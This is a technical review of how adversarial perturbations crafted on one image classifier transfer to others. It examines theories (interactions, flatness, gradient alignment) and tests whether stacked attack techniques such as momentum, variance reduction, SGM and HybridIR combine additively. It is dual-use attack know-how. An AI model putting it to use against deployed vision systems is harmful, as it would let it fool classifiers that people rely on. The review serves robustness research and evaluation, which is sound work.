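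Momentum removed half of the excess over the single step, and it does the same in the general formulas. For m steps of size α, the plain attack's average excess is α³m²(m − 1)·U, where U depends on g and H. The proof that U is not negative assumes that each pixel's own contribution is tiny compared with the sum over all pixels. Wang, Ren and colleagues checked this on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, after replacing the usual activation function with a smooth one that has a well-defined Hessian.

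Part of the excess arises because the perturbations differ in length. If all three perturbations in the example are the same length as the single-step one, the interactions become 0.80, 0.83 and 0.82, and about two-thirds of the excess disappears. Wang, Ren and colleagues match the total step size and acknowledge that this only roughly balances the lengths.

The propositions omit the sign function, which is a more serious gap. In the example, an attack that used the sign function would raise both pixels by the same amount at every step, so one large step, two small steps and two steps with momentum would all produce the same perturbation. The main experiments use the sign function, so the propositions apply to a different procedure from the one they are meant to explain.

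Proposition 3 also concerns a revised form of MI that keeps a running average of the gradients without normalising them. If μ = 1, averaging instead of summing makes no difference once the attack takes the sign of the result. Dropping the normalisation can matter because it changes the weight of each gradient. Wang, Ren and colleagues write that a proof for all types of MI "is still a challenge".

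The second proposition, on VR, treats the gradient and Hessian at any point as smoothed values plus independent random errors. Averaging over noisy copies removes these errors and the extra interaction that comes from squaring them. The result holds on average over images and requires errors at different pixels to be independent. That assumption is doubtful because neighbouring pixels pass through the same filters in a convolutional network.

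SGM has no proposition of its own, only an argument by analogy with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had proved that dropout reduces interactions, and shrinking the gradient from residual branches is said to resemble dropout. But SGM multiplies the gradient from every branch by a fixed factor and switches nothing off at random.

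### Measured interactions

Wang, Ren and colleagues also measured the average interaction for two of the techniques on four source models. PGD is their plain multi-step attack.

| Source model | PGD | SGM | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | −0.012 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.270 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.395 | 0.242 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.137 |

Both techniques lower interactions on every source model, SGM more on the ResNets and VR more on the DenseNets. This allows a rough test of whether lower interactions improve transfer. If they do, SGM should transfer better from the ResNets and VR from the DenseNets. This holds for 18 of 26 source-target pairings in the 2020 success rates, and for 21, with one tie, when the group repeated the attacks on 1,000 images in 2022. The predicted ranking is mostly right, but the pairings share source models and images,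 so they are far from 26 independent tests.

The level of interaction is a less reliable guide to transfer when the attacks use different source models. SGM on ResNet-34 has the lowest interaction in the table and fooled Inception v3 on 65.3% of images, but VR on DenseNet-121 fooled it on 74.9% despite clearly higher interaction.

The main evidence for the correlation comes from eight source–target pairs of ResNets and DenseNets. Wang, Ren and colleagues varied the penalty that keeps the perturbation small and stopped every attack at the same perturbation length. In each pair, the settings with lower average interaction produced perturbations that transferred better. Varying the penalty may also change other properties of the perturbation, so the correlation alone can't show that lower interaction causes better transfer.

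The interaction loss is closer to a direct intervention. Adding it raised success rates in nearly every pairing of models, and a larger λ raised them further. Perturbations optimised only to minimise interactions, without the classification loss, still transferred better than random noise. This is good evidence that the penalty helps, but the formula for I_ab shows that the penalty also changes the curvature of the loss along the perturbation.

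Interactions alone can't explain why momentum transferred much better than the single-step attack in Dong and colleagues' experiments. In the formulas, momentum leaves an attack with more interaction than a single step, so the single-step attack should transfer best. The single-step attack was also weaker on its source model. Transfer must therefore depend on how strongly an attack raises the loss as well as on how much its parts interact.

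### The extension to twelve methods

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the theory. They keep the quadratic approximation and assume that the perturbation doesn't significantly change which of the network's activations are switched on. They also mostly ignore the sign function and clipping. Under the quadratic approximation the interactions, including each unit's interaction with itself, add up to

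δᵀHδ

This is the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. When the curvature is small, the loss rises almost linearly, and each unit's contribution barely depends on whether the others are present.

By the formula, a single step of total size β moves the image by βγ in a direction where the loss has slope γ and curvature κ, while infinitely many tiny steps of the same total size move it by γ(e^{βκ} − 1)/κ. With β = 1, the tiny steps go 1.05 times as far as the single step when κ is 0.1, and 3.19 times as far when κ is 2. A multi-step attack therefore makes more of its movement in the most sharply curved directions than a single-step attack does. Zhang and colleagues also prove that multi-step perturbations have larger interactions than single-step perturbations of the same length, which deals with the problem of size in the 2020 proof.

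The title promises a proof for twelve methods, but the support varies a good deal from one to the next.

| Method | What it does | Support for lower interactions |
|---|---|---|
| MI | Accumulates past gradients | Proof for the running-average form |
| RAP | Raises the lowest loss nearby | Proof for infinitely many tiny steps |
| IL | Amplifies an existing perturbation's effect on a middle layer | Proof for infinitely many tiny steps |
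| LinBP | Ignores activation functions in the backward pass | Proof for two classes |
| PI | Spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels | Proof for two classes |
| Adversarially trained source | Computes the attack on a more robust model | Proof for the average over images |
| IA | Fine-tunes the source to produce examples unlike its training data | Proof for a single step |
| VR | Averages gradients over noisy copies | Proof for a single step |
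| SGM | Weights the gradient towards skip connections | Analogy with dropout |
| GhostNet | Randomly alters layers and skip connections in the source | Analogy with SGM and VR |
| FD | Replaces the source's upper layers with two-layer networks | Argument that shallow networks are closer to linear |
| FI | Disrupts features that stay important when parts of the image are masked | Argument that masking mostly removes large interactions |

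Zhang and colleagues say they also verified the reductions empirically. Each proposition about a method compares an attack that uses the method with one that doesn't, so none covers a combination. DI and TI, two of the techniques attackers most often combine, appear in the paper's list of earlier methods but not among the twelve.

The paper also claims to prove the negative correlation itself. The argument starts with a theorem that a source model whose predictions are more evenly balanced among the wrong classes gives perturbations with smaller interactions. The theorem covers single-step attacks and needs a further assumption about the predictions.

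The second part, which connects balanced predictions to transfer, rests on an example. Suppose the right class is cat and the source model's second choice is dog. The attack will push the image towards dog, which may do little to a target whose second choice is horse. A source with no clear second choice gives an attack that mainly weakens cat, which should work on both models. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't prove that real networks behave this way. Zhang and colleagues call the mathematical analysis of transferability an ill-defined problem, because nobody knows in advance how the source and target will differ. They add that perfectly even predictions over all classes would make transfer worse.

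### From one mechanism to overlapping gains

Even if the theory is right and every technique works by lowering interactions, the gains from combining them may or may not add up. Suppose the plain attack has an average interaction of 0.9, technique A lowers it by 0.4, and technique B lowers it by 0.3. If A and B weaken interactions between different pairs of units, combining them could lower the average to 0.2. If B only removes interactions that A already removes, the average stays at 0.5.

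Under the 2020 formulas, running MI and VR together is the same as running momentum on the smoothed loss, so momentum still halves the excess that remains after smoothing. If VR alone leaves 60% of the plain attack's excess and MI alone leaves 50%, the pair should leave 30%, whereas adding the two reductions would predict 10%. The pair should therefore have fewer interactions than either technique alone, but the combined reduction is smaller than the sum of the two separate reductions.

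That prediction is about interactions, and neither paper derives how success rates depend on them. Success could rise faster than interactions fall if a small reduction is enough to push many images over the target's decision boundary, or it could barely change if most images have already crossed it. The theory therefore doesn't predict whether gains in success are additive on any of the scales in the first section.

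It is also unclear how far interaction can be reduced. Zhang and colleagues show that total interaction can't fall below zero when cross-entropy loss is the attack's score, which suggests that a good enough combination of techniques would eventually leave nothing to reduce. But the measured values use raw class scores, which allow negative interactions. The value for SGM on ResNet-34 was already slightly below zero, and the interaction loss pushes perturbations towards more negative interactions.

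According to Zhang and colleagues, the interaction loss still helps attacks that already reduce interactions because different attacks produce perturbations in different regions, and the loss then finds a direction for further reduction near each one. This could be true, but it would fit almost any result, because an extra gain of any size could be attributed to how much the first technique had left to reduce. HybridIR had higher success rates than the component attacks tested alone, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

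A better test would measure the average interaction and the success rate for all sixteen on-off combinations of MI, VR, SGM and the interaction loss, using the same images and perturbation length. The table of measured interactions above covers three of the sixteen. If lower interaction is the only reason the techniques help, and the attacks are equally strong on the source model, then combinations with the same average interaction should have the same success rate on a given target model.

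The interaction loss makes this practical because λ controls how strongly interactions are reduced. A researcher could raise λ in an attack without VR until its interactions match those of the VR attack. If the VR attack still transferred better, VR would also have to be improving transfer by some means other than reducing interactions.

### Flat regions of the loss

The flatness account, which motivated PGN, holds that adversarial images transfer best when they lie in broad, flat regions of the source model's loss. It is mathematically close to the interaction account because both involve the Hessian (H). If the loss were quadratic, its curvature would be the same everywhere, and a lower H would improve transfer under both accounts. In a real network, interactions depend on the route from the clean image to the adversarial one, while flatness depends on the loss around the adversarial image.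 RAP belongs to both accounts because it is a flatness attack and one of the twelve methods.

If flatness is the shared mechanism, techniques that sample or search the same neighbourhood, such as VR, VMI, RAP and PGN, should overlap the most. Once one of them has found a broad region of high loss, the others should add little. SGM doesn't use nearby images, so it should overlap with them less. DI could overlap with them a lot or a little, because it optimises for high loss under resizing, and a loss that stays high under small pixel noise may not stay high under resizing.

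Recent work disputes which kind of flatness matters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* distinguishes two measures. Zeroth-order flatness, which it associates with RAP, is the largest fall in the loss between the adversarial image and any point in its neighbourhood. First-order flatness, which it associates with PGN, is the neighbourhood's radius times the steepest slope within it. A lower value of either measure means a flatter region. The paper argues that RAP can settle on a poor spot when its search radius is too small, and that PGN can settle on a small flat patch next to a sharp drop, a problem it calls deceptive flatness. It proposes penalising a weighted average of the two measures.

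That implies that combining two flatness penalties can do more than using one, but the theoretical support for this is thin. In the paper's first inequality, the combined measure is an upper bound on how much the adversarial loss near the image can exceed its value at the image. Zeroth-order flatness alone is already such a bound by definition, so the inequality gives no reason to add the other measure.

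Deceptive flatness may also come partly from sampling. Within an ordinary ball of radius ξ, the loss can't change by more than ξ times the steepest slope, so the exact first-order measure would reflect any drop inside the ball. But PGN samples random points instead of finding the one where the slope is steepest, so it can miss a narrow drop. If this is the main cause of deceptive flatness, better sampling could reduce it as much as a second penalty would.

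Tao, Peng and Wang (2026), in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, make a different objection. They argue that earlier attacks flatten the loss at a nearby low point but ignore the path that leads to it. Their attack, PFA, steps a distance ρ back against the gradient and averages the loss along the way:

S(x) = (1/n) · Σ J( x − (i/n) · ρ · u ),  for i = 1 to n

Here u is the gradient scaled to length 1, and they use n = 5. The attack maximises (1 − γ)·J + γ·S, where γ is the weight on the path term S.

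With n = 1, the path has only its end point, and PFA follows the same weighted average of two gradients as PGN. With n = 5, the five points lie on average 0.6 of the way along it. If the loss is roughly quadratic over this short distance, averaging the five gradients gives about the same result as one gradient at 0.6ρ. PFA would then be PGN with a slightly different step, and any advantage would have to come from the ways the loss departs from a quadratic.

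The results fit that reading fairly well. Tao and colleagues compared the two attacks from three source models, and PFA had the higher success rate on all eight targets for each source. The margins were small, however. The average success rate over nine models, including the source, rose from 60.0% with PGN to 61.6% with PFA when the source was Inception v3, from 81.9% to 83.0% with ResNet-50, and from 85.2% to 86.0% with DenseNet-121. PFA also uses six gradients at each sampled point, compared with two for PGN.

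PFA already combines techniques, since its algorithm includes momentum and samples random points around the image. The flatness account suggests that adding PGN to PFA would achieve very little, because the two make nearly the same correction. Adding SGM or an input transformation would be more promising.

### Gradient alignment

A simpler account starts from the target. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by approximately

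δ · g_target

If the perturbation has a fixed length and follows the source model's gradient, this rise is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the source's and target's gradients. A technique that brings the source's gradient closer to the direction of the target's should therefore improve transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues mention gradient alignment among the factors that Demontis and colleagues (2019) and others had already explored. Wu and colleagues' measurements of gradient direction under VR are direct evidence for gradient alignment.

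The smoothness of the models also matters, because the formula uses the target's gradient at the clean image. If that gradient changes direction sharply within the perturbation budget, good alignment at the clean image poorly predicts the loss at the perturbed image. On a smoother target, alignment predicts the loss well for larger perturbations.

This account gives a prediction for stacks. Suppose the source's gradient is the sum of a part it shares with the target and an orthogonal part of its own. Let r be the squared length of the source's own part divided by that of the shared part. The cosine between the source's gradient and the shared direction is then 1/√(1 + r). Now suppose techniques A and B each halve r by removing different components, so that together they quarter it.

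| Starting r | Plain attack | A or B alone | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The combined gain in alignment is larger than the sum of the separate gains when the source and target models' gradients have little in common, and smaller when the gradients are already similar. Stacked techniques might therefore look better than additive on an architecture very different from the source's and worse than additive on a similar one, even though they change the source's gradient in the same way in both cases. If techniques A and B remove the same component of that gradient, adding the second gives no further gain on either target.

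The accounts differ most usefully on combining SGM with VR. Under the interaction account, both techniques reduce the same quantity, while the flatness account gives little reason to expect overlap. The alignment account doesn't predict whether they overlap, but a researcher with access to the target could test this by computing the cosine for the plain attack, SGM, VR and the pair. If VR raises the cosine by just as much when SGM is already present, the two techniques are removing different source-specific parts of the gradient.

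## Stacking experiments by attack designers on unsecured targets

When Wu and colleagues introduced variance reduction in 2018, they also combined it with momentum. They attacked each of three networks (ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and VGG-13) from the other two, taking five steps of 5 levels each. They compared momentum alone, variance reduction alone and the two together. The comparison leaves out the plain attack, but another table in the paper gives its rates for the same pairings, with the same number and size of steps.

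| Source → target | Plain | MI | VR | MI + VR | Gain over VR | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → DenseNet-121 | 49.2 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 86.5 | 13.4 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-18 → VGG-13 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 9.0 | 90.1 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-18 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 6.6 | 93.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-13 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 80.3 | 86.7 | 6.4 | 90.3 |
| VGG-13 → ResNet-18 | 26.8 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 74.3 | 15.7 | 74.9 |
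| VGG-13 → DenseNet-121 | 15.9 | 28.4 | 44.7 | 60.9 | 16.2 | 57.2 |

Combining the two techniques works better than using either one alone in all six pairings, so the gain is cumulative. The combination also requires nothing extra from an attacker already running VR.

The combined gain, in percentage points, is close to the sum of the two separate gains. Five pairings fall short of that sum by 0.6 to 3.6 points, and one exceeds it by 3.7. This is better than one might expect, given that both techniques average gradients.

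The near-additivity is less certain than the cumulative gain because the plain rates come from a separate experiment. Wu and colleagues drew 5,000 images at random for each experiment, keeping only those that every model in that experiment classified correctly, and the results vary between experiments. With the same steps, noise level and number of copies, VR from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 scores 44.7% in one table and 49.2% in another. That 4.5-point difference is larger than any departure from additivity. The pair exceeds the multiplied-survival prediction in all six pairings, and would still do so if every plain rate were off by 4.5 points in either direction.

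The same tables suggest that using 100 steps did not weaken the plain attack in the equal-compute comparison. Its success rate was higher with 100 small steps than with five large ones, at 62.2% versus 58.7% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and 24.1% versus 15.9% in the other direction. VR still led by 20.0 and 25.1 points, respectively.

Wu and colleagues also added VR to an ensemble attack, which computes one perturbation on several source models at once. With three ResNets as sources, VR raised the attack's success rate against DenseNet-121 from 43.0% to 75.5%, counting an attack as successful when the true label was not among the model's top five guesses. They don't report this measure for VR with a single source, so their results don't show how much the ensemble adds to VR.

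### HybridIR against its parts

Wang, Ren and colleagues tested HybridIR, which stacks MI, VR, SGM and the interaction loss (IR). They crafted adversarial examples on ResNet-34, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, and the seven unsecured targets were VGG-16, ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, SENet-154, Inception v3, Inception v4 and Inception-ResNet v2. Excluding pairs with the same source and target leaves 26 pairings. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and every attack ran for 100 steps of 2/255.

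HybridIR beat the best of its four components in all 26 pairings, by 9.9 points on average. The smallest margin was 0.5 points, for transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, where VR alone already scored 98.6%. The largest was 16.2 points, for transfer from ResNet-34 to Inception-ResNet v2.

The paper summarises the improvement as a rise from 48.9–98.5% to 69.8–99.1%. This overstates the gain at the low end, because 48.9% is VR's rate on that pairing and SGM alone reached 53.6%. HybridIR also used far more computation than MI, VR or SGM, because it includes the computationally intensive interaction loss.

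### Choosing the best step

With steps of 2/255, an attack can reach its perturbation limit in eight steps, and the other 92 move the perturbation around within that limit. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that MI transferred best at an intermediate step. The ranking of attacks could therefore depend on when they stop.

To deal with this, they chose the step by leave-one-out validation. For each image i, they found the step at which the attack fooled the target on the largest share of the other images, and then scored image i's perturbation at that step:

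t_i* = the step t that maximises the average, over all j ≠ i, of [ f(x_{j,t}) ≠ y_j ]

The term in square brackets equals 1 if the target misclassifies image j at step t and 0 otherwise. Leaving out image i keeps its own result from affecting which step is chosen for it.

However, this procedure uses the target's predictions on all the other images, and an attacker who cannot query the target doesn't have those predictions. The published rates are therefore closer to what each attack achieves with a well-chosen stopping point than to what an attacker could expect in practice.

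The selection probably makes the comparison with MI fairer. If Wang, Ren and colleagues had scored every attack at step 100, MI would have done worse and HybridIR's lead over it would probably have been larger. The effect on other comparisons is harder to predict, since each attack may peak at a different step. The main text describes the selection only for the baselines, while the appendix presents it as a general rule for comparing methods. If the selection was not applied to HybridIR, its margins are more likely too small than too large.

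### One pairing on three scales

The pairing from ResNet-34 to Inception-ResNet v2 has the largest margin and is also a good test of additivity, because the plain attack leaves plenty of room for improvement.

| Attack | Success rate | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by | Share of plain attack's survivors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23.9% | | | |
| MI | 35.3% | 11.4 | 1.74 | 0.850 |
| VR | 48.9% | 25.0 | 3.05 | 0.671 |
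| SGM | 53.6% | 29.7 | 3.68 | 0.610 |
| IR | 49.1% | 25.2 | 3.07 | 0.669 |
| HybridIR | 69.8% | 45.9 | 7.36 | 0.397 |

The four separate gains sum to 91.3 points, which would put the stack at an impossible 115.2%. HybridIR's actual gain is about half that sum.

On the log-odds scale, the four multipliers combine to about 59.8. Multiplying the plain attack's odds of 0.314 by this figure gives predicted odds of 18.8, or a success rate of 94.9%. On the survival scale, the four shares multiply to 0.233. The target would still classify 0.233 × 76.1% = 17.7% of the images correctly, for a predicted success rate of 82.3%.

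HybridIR falls short of all three predictions. The ceiling makes the percentage-point prediction impossible to reach, but it doesn't explain why HybridIR is 12.5 points below the predicted 82.3%.

HybridIR falls short of the survival prediction in all 26 pairings. That prediction is always the lowest of the three when every technique helps on its own, so a stack that falls short of it also falls short of the other two. MI and VR together exceeded the same prediction in all six of Wu and colleagues' pairings, so the overlap in HybridIR may come mostly from SGM and the interaction loss, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

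### SGM with the interaction loss

SGM and IR are the only two components for which Wang, Ren and colleagues report results with neither, each alone, and both together. Five of the 26 pairings show the range of results.

| Source → target | Plain | SGM | IR | SGM + IR | Gain over best part | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 → Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.9 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 8.9 | −16.3 |
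| DenseNet-121 → Inception-ResNet v2 | 29.1 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 15.8 | −11.3 |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 55.5 | 87.7 | 71.6 | 92.6 | 4.9 | −11.2 |
| DenseNet-201 → ResNet-152 | 72.7 | 93.5 | 85.4 | 91.1 | −2.4 | −15.1 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-201 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 94.3 | −4.2 | −10.9 |

Combining IR with SGM beats either one alone in 24 of the 26 pairings, but their gains overlap heavily. IR adds an average of 21.6 points to the plain attack and only 5.9 to SGM. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains in every pairing, and in 21 of them the combination also falls short of the survival prediction.

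The interaction account predicts some overlap between the gains from IR and SGM, and more on the ResNets, where SGM brought interactions close to zero. IR does add less to SGM on the ResNets, an average of 4.9 points compared with 7.0 on the DenseNets. But Wang, Ren and colleagues gave the interaction loss twice the weight on the DenseNets, which could also explain the difference.

In two model pairings, adding IR to SGM lowers success. When attacks transfer from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, IR raises the plain attack's success by 6.7 points but lowers SGM's by 4.2, so its effect depends on what it is combined with. On 1,000 images, the 4.2-point drop would be about five standard errors. The drop in the other pairing, DenseNet-201 to ResNet-152, is 2.4 points, which would be only about two standard errors.

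The interaction loss also lowered some success rates when the source was an ensemble of ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. The largest drop was on ResNet-152, from 99.9% to 94.1%, but that model is part of the ensemble, so the drop is not a failure of transfer. On DenseNet-201, which is not in the ensemble, success fell from 96.8% to 94.0%. On the other five targets, it rose by 4.7 to 19.3 points.

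All four drops occurred where the attack without IR already succeeded on more than 93% of images. That left little room for improvement, and the penalty may have hurt more by diverting steps from raising the source model's loss than it helped by improving transfer.

### The run that would isolate the interaction loss

Wang, Ren and colleagues report seven of the sixteen possible combinations of HybridIR's four techniques: the plain attack, each technique alone, SGM with IR, and all four together. They do not report MI, VR and SGM together without IR, in either the main tables or the appendices. That combination matters most for judging the paper's proposal, because IR's interaction loss is the new component and requires the most computation.

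HybridIR scores 69.8% from ResNet-34 to Inception-ResNet v2. IR's contribution to that score could be anywhere from nothing, if MI, VR and SGM together already reached 69.8%, to 16.2 points, if together they scored only the 53.6% that SGM scores alone. Wu and colleagues' results make the top of that range unlikely, because adding momentum to VR gained at least 6 points in every pairing they tested. The tables don't narrow the range much further.

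In the paper's tables, adding MI and VR together to SGM and IR raises success in every pairing, by 1.1 to 11.7 points and by 6.5 on average. The paper reports results for HybridIR with all four techniques but no run that leaves out just one, so the separate contributions of MI and VR are unknown.

### Rewarding agreement between source models

With several source models, a regularisation term can favour perturbations on which the models agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one called Similar Target (ST). (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who analysed twelve methods.) ST maximises

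λ₁ · (average loss over the source models) + λ₂ · (sum of the cosine similarities between their gradients)

The second term steers the image towards regions where the models' gradients point the same way. If λ₂ is too large, the attack cannot raise the loss, and if it is too small, the term no longer improves transfer.

Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on four ResNets and two adversarially trained models, and tested them on 16 unsecured targets with 1,000 images. Averaged over those targets, MI scored 82.1% and MI with ST scored 96.3%, a gain of 14.2 points. The paper describes how to combine ST with DI, TI and VMI, but its results tables pair ST only with MI, so they don't show how much ST would add to a stronger attack.

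The same tables contain a more informative stacking test of three older attacks, all built on momentum (MI). MI-SAM adds a search for flat regions, MI-CSE adds a reward for gradient similarity much like ST's, and MI-CWA adds both. With MI alone as the baseline, they form a complete 2×2 design.

| | Without the similarity reward | With the similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Without the flatness search | 82.1% (MI) | 96.1% (MI-CSE) |
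| With the flatness search | 88.2% (MI-SAM) | 96.1% (MI-CWA) |

The flatness search adds 6.1 points to MI but almost nothing once the similarity reward is present, so combining them gives no meaningful cumulative gain. MI-CWA, which uses both, comfortably beats the plain attack. Against MI-CSE, which uses only the similarity reward, it wins on eight targets, loses on seven and ties on one. Many of these rates are close to 100%, so they may understate what the search can add. But the search gave no meaningful gain on harder targets either. On the transformer Swin-S, MI-CSE scored 88.6% and MI-CWA 87.6%, and on MaxViT they scored 85.8% and 85.9%.

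### One add-on over many base attacks

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, tested a single add-on, LI-Boost, on a wide range of attacks. They had noticed that a perturbation often stops working if it moves by a few pixels while the image stays in place. LI-Boost averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the perturbation δ:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇_δ J(x + shift_n(δ))

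The LI-Boost experiments used N = 30 and shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. TI shifts the image and the perturbation together, whereas LI-Boost shifts only the perturbation. If the source model's gradient stayed the same under these shifts, both methods would reduce to blurring a single gradient. The experiments don't include TI among the base attacks, so they don't test LI-Boost with the method it is most likely to overlap with.

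Liu and Wang used ResNet-50 as the source model to attack 5,000 images in ten steps, and built the base attacks on momentum by default. Their printed averages combine the source model, unsecured targets and secured targets, but the averages below cover only the eight unsecured targets. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures. SIA transforms separate blocks of the image, SID packs shrunken copies of the image into blocks, and BFA disrupts the source model's internal features.

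| Base attack | Base alone | With LI-Boost | Gain in points | Share of remaining images gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 28.2% | 41.6% | 13.4 | 19% |
| SGM | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.1 | 31% |
| DIM | 45.6% | 57.9% | 12.3 | 23% |
| VMI | 49.3% | 62.6% | 13.3 | 26% |
| SIA | 75.6% | 86.8% | 11.2 | 46% |
| PGN | 78.0% | 81.0% | 3.0 | 14% |
| BFA | 78.2% | 82.2% | 4.1 | 19% |
| SID | 87.4% | 93.5% | 6.2 | 49% |

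Stacking adds fewer percentage points when the base attack is stronger. Liu and Wang report results for 16 base attacks from ResNet-50. LI-Boost adds an average of 14.8 points to the eight that score below 60% alone and 6.9 points to the eight that score above 60%.

For attacks that transform the input, the ceiling is enough to explain this. Adding LI-Boost cuts DIM's failures by 23%, SIA's by 46% and SID's by 49%, so by that measure it helps the stronger attacks more.

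LI-Boost adds 3.0 points to PGN and 11.2 to SIA, even though PGN starts only 2.4 points higher. PGN already averages gradients over a wide neighbourhood of the image, so LI-Boost's averaging may have less to improve. VMI also samples a neighbourhood but gains 13.3 points. Its neighbourhood is half as wide, which might explain the difference, but the experiment doesn't vary the width.

Each row of the table can be read as a 2×2 design with MI as the baseline. VMI alone adds 21.1 points to MI, LI-Boost alone adds 13.4, and together they add 34.4, almost exactly the sum. SGM and LI-Boost together add 29.6 points, more than the 24.0-point sum of their separate gains. PGN and LI-Boost together add 10.4 points less than the sum of theirs.

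The same comparison includes a misleading gain. ILA, which amplifies a perturbation's effect on a middle layer of the source model, scores 25.4% alone and 38.3% with LI-Boost. But LI-Boost on momentum alone scores 41.6%, so an attacker who already had LI-Boost would do worse on average by adding ILA.

All these increments also include the effect of extra computation. LI-Boost computes 30 gradients for every one the base attack computes, which raises MI from 10 gradients per image to 300. Liu and Wang ran the base attacks at their default settings, so the comparison does not show how much of the increment each attack could have gained by using the same computation for more of its own samples.

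LI-Boost's gain can also grow when the base attack is stronger. Liu and Wang repeated the attacks on an ensemble of four source models, which left five of the unsecured targets outside the ensemble. On those five, using four source models instead of one raised MI from 20.9% to 59.2% and LI-Boost's gain from 13.2 points to 17.2. PGN already reached 90.5% with the ensemble, and LI-Boost added 1.1 points.

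## Systematic tests of many combinations

Liu and Wang kept one add-on fixed and changed the underlying attack, whereas Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) varied the combination itself in *The Ultimate Combo*. Yun's team collected 46 augmentations, image alterations that developers normally use when training classifiers. These include converting the image to greyscale, blurring it, cutting out patches, adding fog and repainting it in the style of a Picasso self-portrait. Each attack averages the gradient over altered copies of the image and uses the average to update its momentum term.

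They tested only ten of the 46 separately. None of the ten could compete with existing attacks on its own, so the more informative test added each one to DST, an established combination of DI, TI and scaled copies of the image. They generated the adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tested them on 11 other networks, four of them adversarially trained. DST alone averaged 81.8%.

| Added to DST | Average success rate | Change in points |
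|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.0% | +5.2 |
| Colour jitter | 85.9% | +4.1 |
| Random erasing | 84.9% | +3.1 |
| Swapped colour channels | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| CutOut (blanks out a patch) | 84.1% | +2.3 |
| Fancy PCA (shifts colours) | 83.5% | +1.7 |
| AutoAugment (a trained network picks the alteration) | 82.9% | +1.1 |
| Sharpening | 80.1% | −1.7 |
| Style transfer | 73.5% | −8.3 |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 54.0% | −27.8 |

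To see whether adding components generally helps, Yun and colleagues then ran every combination of seven: DST, greyscale, CutOut, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment and Admix, which blends in a faint copy of another image. This gave 128 combinations, including 448 pairs that differ by a single component. Adding a component nearly always raised the average success rate or left it unchanged. The exceptions involved style transfer and sharpening, which sometimes lowered it.

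This is the broadest evidence so far for cumulative gains, because a combination that matches or beats all its subsets also matches or beats its best component. It provides little evidence about additivity, because Yun and colleagues don't report how large the increments were. They also don't report in how many of the 448 cases transferability fell.

The best of the 128 combinations used everything except style transfer, even though sharpening had lowered the score when added to DST alone. Averaged over all source models and the unsecured targets, DST scored 82.1%, DST with greyscale 86.2%, and the six-part combination 89.6%. Greyscale therefore accounted for 4.1 of the 7.5 points gained by adding five techniques to DST. The other four added only 3.4 points, but they removed 25% of the failures that remained after greyscale was added, whereas greyscale removed 23% of the failures left by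 DST.

### Parallel and serial composition

The same augmentations can give very different results depending on how an attacker combines them. In serial composition, each augmentation is applied to the output of the one before. In parallel composition, each is applied to its own copy of the image, and the attack averages the resulting gradients. Yun and colleagues used parallel composition for everything except the parts of DST. When they combined the augmentations serially instead, the average success rate fell from 88.9% to 26.1%.

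The likely reason is that serial composition distorts the image too much. Inception v3 correctly classified 82.4% of the altered clean images under parallel composition but only 21.0% under serial composition. If the source model can no longer classify an image correctly, the gradient computed on that image is of little use for fooling any model.

Order also matters in serial composition. Converting an image to greyscale before pasting in a patch leaves the patch in colour, while converting it afterwards turns the patch grey too. Parallel composition has no order within a step. The finding that more components rarely hurt therefore applies to averaging over separate copies, since the serial result shows that adding components can hurt badly when they are applied in sequence.

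### Iterations and step size

Some of a technique's apparent gain can come from the settings used with it. Zhang, Yao and Wang (*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, 2024) measured this before testing any combination. This group did not write the twelve-method analysis or Similar Target. They computed perturbations on VGG-16 for 10,000 images. Their averages may include VGG-16 itself, because the paper lists seven models including it and then reports results on "the other seven".

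They varied the number of steps from 1 to 20. I-FGSM transferred less well as the steps increased, as Dong and colleagues had found, while VMI kept improving and an attack that starts with precomputed momentum transferred best at five. The usual ten steps therefore favour some attacks over others. Step sizes modestly larger than the usual ε/T helped several momentum attacks.

| Attack | Success rate with ten steps | Success rate with best settings |
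|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% |
| MI | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| VMI | 69.5% | 73.8% |

Momentum appears to add 19.5 points to I-FGSM with ten steps, but it adds only 5.1 when each attack uses its best settings. Most of the ten-step gain in this experiment therefore offsets damage from the extra steps. Any test of additivity that uses ten-step I-FGSM as its baseline will overstate the separate gains, so the combined attack will be compared with a sum that is too high.

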